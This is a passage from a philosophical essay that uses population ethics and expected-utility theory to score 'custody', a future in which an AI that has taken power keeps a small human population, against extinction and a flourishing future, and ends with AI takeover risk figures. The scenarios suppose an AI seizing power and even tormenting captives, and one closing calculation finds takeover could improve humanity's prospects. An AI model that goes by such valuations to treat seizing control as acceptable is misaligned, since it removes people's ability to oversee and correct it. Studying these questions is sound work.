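The effect disappears if we divide total welfare by the number of years lived. Custody contains 10¹² years of life, each worth 0.02, whether its lives are long or short. Suppose for now that past people also lived a hundred years each, so that the past contains 10¹³ years worth 0.01 each. Custody then raises average welfare per year to about 0.0109 and scores 0.09 in both cases. We have to count years as people experience them, since an upload running at ten times normal speed would live through ten years in one calendar year.

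Critical levels can work the same way. Duclos and Housseini (2015), in *Quality, quantity and duration of lives*, note that a critical level for whole lives favours longer lives, while one that applies to each period of life does not. If we subtract 0.01 per year instead of 1 per life, custody comes out 10¹⁰ units better than extinction with either length of life. The choice of unit also affects historical comparisons. Duclos and Housseini found that the world of 2010 was between 1.8 and 407 times as good as that of 1910, depending on how they treated the quality, number and length of lives.

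But past people did not live a hundred years. If they averaged fifty, each year of their lives was also worth 0.02, and the kept people are twice as well off only because they live twice as long. Extinction, custody and the flourishing future then all have the same average, so custody has no score. If past people averaged forty years, each year was worth 0.025, and both custody and the flourishing future rank below extinction. It is hard to accept that the world is made worse when people live more than twice as long as their ancestors, with only slightly less welfare per year.

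Averaging over years also brings back the problem of killing. Hurka imagines someone who has enjoyed 1,000 units of happiness a year and will enjoy only 900 a year from now on. If we should maximize the average over the moments of a life, this person should die now. An average over everyone's years has a similar implication whenever a person's remaining years would be below the overall average, but an average over whole lives does not.

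Another reason to count lives is that some parts of welfare may not belong to any particular year. Arrhenius gives accomplishments and posthumous fame as the standard examples. Some philosophers also think a life that improves is better than one that declines, even if the years add up to the same total. The boundaries between people may also matter in themselves. *Separateness of Persons* gives the example of going to the dentist, where the person who suffers now also benefits later. Critics of utilitarianism object to treating trade-offs between different people in the same way. But averaging over lives does little to answer this objection, since one person's gain can still make up for another's loss.

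Hurka raises a symmetry objection to counting whole lives, adapted from Henry Sidgwick. The standard average view adds welfare across years but averages it across people. A defender needs some relevant difference between years and people to justify this, and Hurka doubts there is one. The view also leads to a version of the Repugnant Conclusion within a single life. A million-year life at 0.0002 units a year has a lifetime welfare of 200, so it counts as just as good as 10,000 years at 0.02, and an even longer life at 0.0002 would count as better. Duclos and Housseini call a result of this kind the "repugnant temporal conclusion". Many people would reject it for the same reason they would choose eighty years as a human over any length of time as a mildly contented oyster.

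A 10,000-year life may not belong to one person in the sense that matters. Someone in their fiftieth century might remember almost nothing of their first. If we counted each century as a separate life, custody would again contain 10¹⁰ lives at welfare level 2, and average welfare would return to 1.09. Tarsney and Thomas note that weighting by lifespan is especially natural for those who think that stages of people, rather than whole people, ultimately matter.

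Defenders of whole lives often appeal to the intuition that it is better to extend an existing child's life than to have another child. Arrhenius argues that this intuition is about not making anyone worse off for no one's benefit. He imagines a couple who can either give their existing child a long life and have a second child with a short one, or give the existing child the short life and have a different second child with the long one. On a critical-level view these choices are equally good, but he expects most people to favour the first. If he is right, the intuition supports longer lives for people alive at the takeover, but not for people born in custody half a million years later, because different people would be born under each policy. Lewis goes further against the intuition in *How much life does a man need?*, arguing that extra years add more value as new lives than as extensions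 of lives already worth living.

The case for counting whole lives rather than years looks weakest when the lives are bad. Suppose the AI torments its captives, and either 10¹⁰ people live a hundred years each with a lifetime welfare of −2, or 10⁸ people live 10,000 years each with a lifetime welfare of −200. The total suffering is the same. With past humans included, the first outcome lowers the average to about 0.73 and the second only to about 0.80, so the average view ranks the second outcome higher, though each captive suffers for a hundred times as long. A critical-level view with c at 1 also ranks the second higher, by 9.9 × 10⁹ units.

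## Choosing between custody and a gamble on a better future

The scores so far compare outcomes that are certain to happen, but choices about AI involve probabilities. Suppose an AI that already holds all power offers humanity a choice between certain custody for a small population and a lottery that hands control back with some probability and otherwise ends in extinction. We can use the custody score to calculate how high that probability must be for the lottery to be better, but only if we add an assumption about risk, which a ranking of guaranteed outcomes doesn't include.

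### The score as betting odds

A ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another, but comparisons with gambles can. *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making* gives the example of a patient who can do nothing and die within weeks, or have surgery that leads either to a long, happy life or to death on the operating table. If the patient's preferences satisfy the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, exactly one probability of success makes the two options equally attractive. Custody by the AI corresponds to the patient's last few weeks, and the gamble on a better future corresponds to the surgery.

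The first two of the four axioms require that any two gambles be comparable and that "better than" be transitive. Continuity requires that, for any three outcomes ranked from best to worst, some mixture of the best and worst is as good as the middle one. Independence requires that the ranking of two gambles stay the same if we mix each of them with the same chance of some third outcome. If a ranking of gambles satisfies all four axioms, we can give every outcome a number so that the better gamble always has the higher expected value. Setting extinction at 0 and the flourishing future at 1 fixes all the other numbers. Custody's number is then the probability of flourishing at which a gamble between flourishing and extinction is as good as certain custody. Moorhouse and MacAskill define the value of a future in this way.

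If custody scores 0.5, certain custody is better than any lottery with less than an even chance of flourishing. If it scores 0.09, a one-in-ten chance of flourishing is slightly better. If it scores 10⁻⁷, even a one-in-a-million chance is better, because that lottery is worth 10⁻⁶, ten times as much as custody, even though it almost always ends in extinction.

Scores below 0 or above 1 also correspond to odds, but the middle-ranked outcome is then extinction or flourishing, respectively, instead of custody. If custody scores 5, a guaranteed flourishing future is only as good as a gamble with a 20% chance of custody and an 80% chance of extinction. If custody scores −0.009, extinction is as good as a gamble with a 0.9% chance of flourishing and a 99.1% chance of custody.

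### The assumption about risk

The earlier scores came from formulas for outcomes that are certain. To read them as odds, we have to assume that each view ranks gambles by the expected value of its own formula. The total view would then rank them by expected total welfare, and the average view by expected average welfare.

The axioms of expected utility theory imply that there is some scale whose expected value we should maximise, but not that the scale is total or average welfare. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) makes this point about saving lives. Even if the value of saving lives is proportional to their number, the axioms don't require anyone to maximise the expected number saved. Someone could prefer saving ten people for certain to an even chance of saving 21 or nobody.

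The last two columns of the table apply a different function to each view's formula. This function ranks the certain outcomes in the same order but gives different odds.

| View | Formula | Score | Alternative function | New score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total view | total welfare, T | 10⁻⁷ | T ÷ (T + 10¹¹) | 0.09 |
| Critical level of 1 | total above the level, C | 10⁻⁷ | C ÷ (C + 10¹⁰) | 0.50 |
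| Average view | average welfare, A | 0.09 | A³ | 0.04 |
| Variable-value view, k = 10¹⁰, future people only | V | 0.50 | V² | 0.25 |

Someone who accepts the total view's ranking can therefore treat custody as favourably in gambles as the average view normally does. Conversely, a supporter of the average view could evaluate a lottery by dividing its expected total welfare by its expected number of people. This rule violates independence, but it ranks outcomes that are certain exactly as the average view does. It makes custody only as good as a 10⁻⁷ chance of flourishing.

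Tarsney and Thomas say it is natural, but not obligatory, to read a view's formula as measuring how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe two ways to understand these differences in value. On the first, they are facts that exist before anyone considers gambles. On the second, which they attribute to Broome, talk of "how much better" is at best ambiguous until comparing gambles gives it a definite meaning.

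On the second approach, the custody score needs support from an argument about gambles, which some views have. Harsanyi's impartial chooser maximises expected average welfare, and Beckstead and Thomas note that some of the best arguments for total and critical-level views, including Broome's, rely on expected value. Variable-value views have less such support, because Hurka designed his view to fit judgements about population size. The table's score of 0.5 is therefore harder to defend as odds than the total view's 10⁻⁷.

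Critical-range views violate the first axiom because they leave some outcomes unranked. With a range from 0.5 to 2.5, and expected values calculated at each level in the range, custody is exactly as good as a 10⁻⁷ chance of flourishing. At any other probability, including certainty, the lottery is neither better nor worse than custody.

### Fanaticism

If we maximise expected total welfare, much smaller chances can also beat custody. If 10⁵² lives at the same welfare are possible, one chance in 10⁴¹ of that future, with extinction otherwise, is ten times as good as custody for certain. Philosophers call this *fanaticism*, the view that for any guaranteed outcome, however good, and any probability, however small, some outcome is so good that having that probability of it is better than the guarantee.

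Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness and show why it is hard to avoid. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, and then offers further swaps. Each one multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, so each looks like an improvement. After 50,000 swaps, the chance of getting anything is less than one in 10²¹. A theory must therefore reject one of these swaps, prefer the final ticket to the first, or deny that "better than" is transitive.

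Views on which value has an upper limit reject one of the swaps. If no outcome can be worth more than some maximum, a gamble that succeeds with probability p and otherwise yields nothing is worth at most p times that maximum. As Forethought's draft on the Saturation View explains, a guaranteed good outcome is then better than any such gamble if p is less than the value of the guaranteed outcome divided by the maximum.

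But that share can be extremely small. The Saturation View has an upper limit, yet on MacAskill's preferred settings custody scores 10⁻⁷ and loses to a one-in-a-million chance of flourishing. The average view and Hurka's simpler formula limit only the value of having more people. If there is no limit to how good a life can be, a one-in-a-trillion chance of a future with an average welfare of 10¹⁵ beats custody on the average view too.

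MacAskill gives an example with a much larger probability. We can have either a pleasant utopia for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of a utopia twenty times the size and a 90% chance of extinction. The expected size is twice as large under the gamble, so a view on which value is proportional to size favours it. MacAskill finds choosing the gamble problematic, even though a 10% chance is not tiny.

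An upper limit on value favors the certain utopia only if the limit is low. Suppose value is T ÷ (T + K), the earlier formula for a limit on the difference humanity makes. The certain, smaller utopia is then better only if K is less than eighteen times its welfare, which means that utopia must already have more than a nineteenth of all possible value.

The average view also ranks a gamble of this kind below custody when only humans count. Guaranteed custody raises the average by 0.091, while a 10% chance of twenty times as many kept people raises it by 0.067 in expectation. But if the average includes 10¹³ animals at welfare 0, the gamble's expected increase is almost twice that of custody.

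### What an upper limit costs

Bounded views can avoid fanaticism only by being extremely cautious about good outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a coin toss that gives someone 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. A second toss gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If the value of 10¹⁰ happy years is already close enough to the upper bound, the first toss is better, because the extra second of misery outweighs the chance of 10⁷⁰ times as many happy years.

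Bounded views can also make the value of our choices depend on people we can't affect. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's cases, we can take a tiny chance of creating some good lives, or a chance a trillion times greater of creating a trillion times as many. The second option seems obviously better. But suppose many good lives already exist in another galaxy in exactly the cases where the second option would succeed. The value of the world is then close to its limit in those cases, so a bounded view may not rank that option higher.

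Unbounded views have problems too. They allow a gamble with infinitely many possible outcomes to be better than every one of those outcomes, so whatever the result, one would rather exchange it for another try. Beckstead and Thomas show that, given some weak assumptions, these views also rank any chance of an infinitely good outcome above every guarantee of a finitely good one.

Mogensen notes that if we extend the standard axioms to gambles with infinitely many outcomes, the scale whose expected value we maximise must have a limit. A supporter of the total view who appeals to these axioms therefore can't maximise expected total welfare in every case. But the axioms don't determine where the limit is. If it is far above the flourishing future, the scale can be almost linear up to that point, and custody's score stays close to 10⁻⁷.

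Ranking a fanatical gamble as better doesn't commit anyone to taking it. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a view on which value is proportional to resources could be combined with a rule against taking such gambles. They still find it wrong to give a small chance of a vast future so much value.

### Not knowing who else exists

Even on the total view, the background population can change the odds if we use a bounded scale for gambles. With the scale T ÷ (T + 10¹¹), custody's score falls from 0.09 to 10⁻⁷ if the universe contains another 10²⁰ units of welfare that we can't affect.

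If we don't know whether that welfare exists, a very unlikely case can decide the result, as it can on the average view. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that only humans have welfare, and otherwise there are 10²⁰ units elsewhere, custody's expected score is still about 0.09.

Bounded views can also depend heavily on unlikely possibilities. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of a utopia whose historians can't rule out a conspiracy theory that the past was terrible. On a bounded view, a policy that helps a few people only if the theory is true can be better than one that helps everyone only if it is false, because a wonderful past would already have brought the world's value close to its upper limit.

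The results are worse if there is a limit on how bad the world can be. In Forethought's example, the universe is equally likely to be empty or to already contain an enormous amount of suffering. We can do nothing or take an option that adds one barely good life in the first case and a trillion lives of suffering in the second. A view with such a limit favours the option if there is enough suffering in the second case, because the extra trillion lives make almost no difference to how bad the world is.

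Uncertainty about the background has the opposite effect on people who simply dislike risk. Lara Buchak defends a theory on which such people give the better outcomes of a gamble less weight than their probabilities. If the weight is the square of the probability and the score is 10⁻⁷, the lottery needs about a one-in-3,000 chance of flourishing, so a one-in-a-million chance is no longer enough.

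But Mogensen shows that uncertainty about welfare elsewhere can cancel this caution. In his example, someone with these weights chooses between two units of welfare for certain and an even chance of one or four. If there is no other welfare, the certain two units are better. But if the rest of the world contains 0, 5 or 10 units, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, both options are risky and the gamble is better. If we are very uncertain about the total welfare elsewhere in the universe, even a cautious supporter of the total view may accept odds closer to one in ten million.

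### Takeover risk

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction given takeover at about 25%. We can treat every other takeover as custody in the reference case, and the absence of takeover as a flourishing future. The value of takeover is then 0.75 times the custody score, or 0.375 if that score is 0.5.

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of takeover is 20% and the chance of extinction given takeover is 25%. One way to improve the odds is to cut the risk of takeover to 19%. Another is to make takeover more survivable by cutting the chance of extinction given takeover to 24%.

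| Custody score | Value of takeover | Gain from cutting takeover risk by one point | Gain from cutting extinction given takeover by one point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁷ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.009 | 0.0002 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

At a score of 0.5, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point is worth about six times as much as making takeover one point more survivable. An easy way to make takeover much more survivable could still be worthwhile, since eliminating the 25% chance of extinction would be worth as much as cutting takeover risk by four points. At a score of 10⁻⁷, eliminating that chance would be worth only as much as cutting takeover risk by half a millionth of a point.

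Greenblatt says that, on typical worldviews, it shouldn't change our actions much whether takeover has a 10% or a 90% chance of causing extinction. If custody scores 10⁻⁷, he is right, because reducing takeover risk by one percentage point is worth 0.01 in either case. At a score of 0.09, the reduction is worth about 8% more if the chance of extinction is 90% than if it is 10%. At 0.5, it is worth 0.0095 if the chance is 90% and 0.0055 if it is 10%, which could change some close decisions. At 0.99, it is worth about eight times as much if the chance is 90%, so his remark fails for anyone who thinks custody is nearly as good as flourishing.

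A high score also makes takeover less bad relative to other dangers. With a score of 0.99 and Greenblatt's 25%, preventing a percentage point of extinction risk from a pandemic is worth almost four times as much as preventing a percentage point of takeover risk. With a score of 10⁻⁷, the two are equally valuable.

These figures assume that humanity flourishes if it avoids takeover. Suppose instead that it has only an even chance of flourishing and otherwise dies out. At a score of 0.5, cutting takeover risk by one point gains only 0.00125, slightly more than making takeover one point more survivable. At 0.99, takeover is worth 0.74 and avoiding it only 0.5, so an AI takeover would improve humanity's prospects. At 10⁻⁷, cutting takeover risk by one point gains 0.005, which is 25 million times as much as making takeover one point more survivable.
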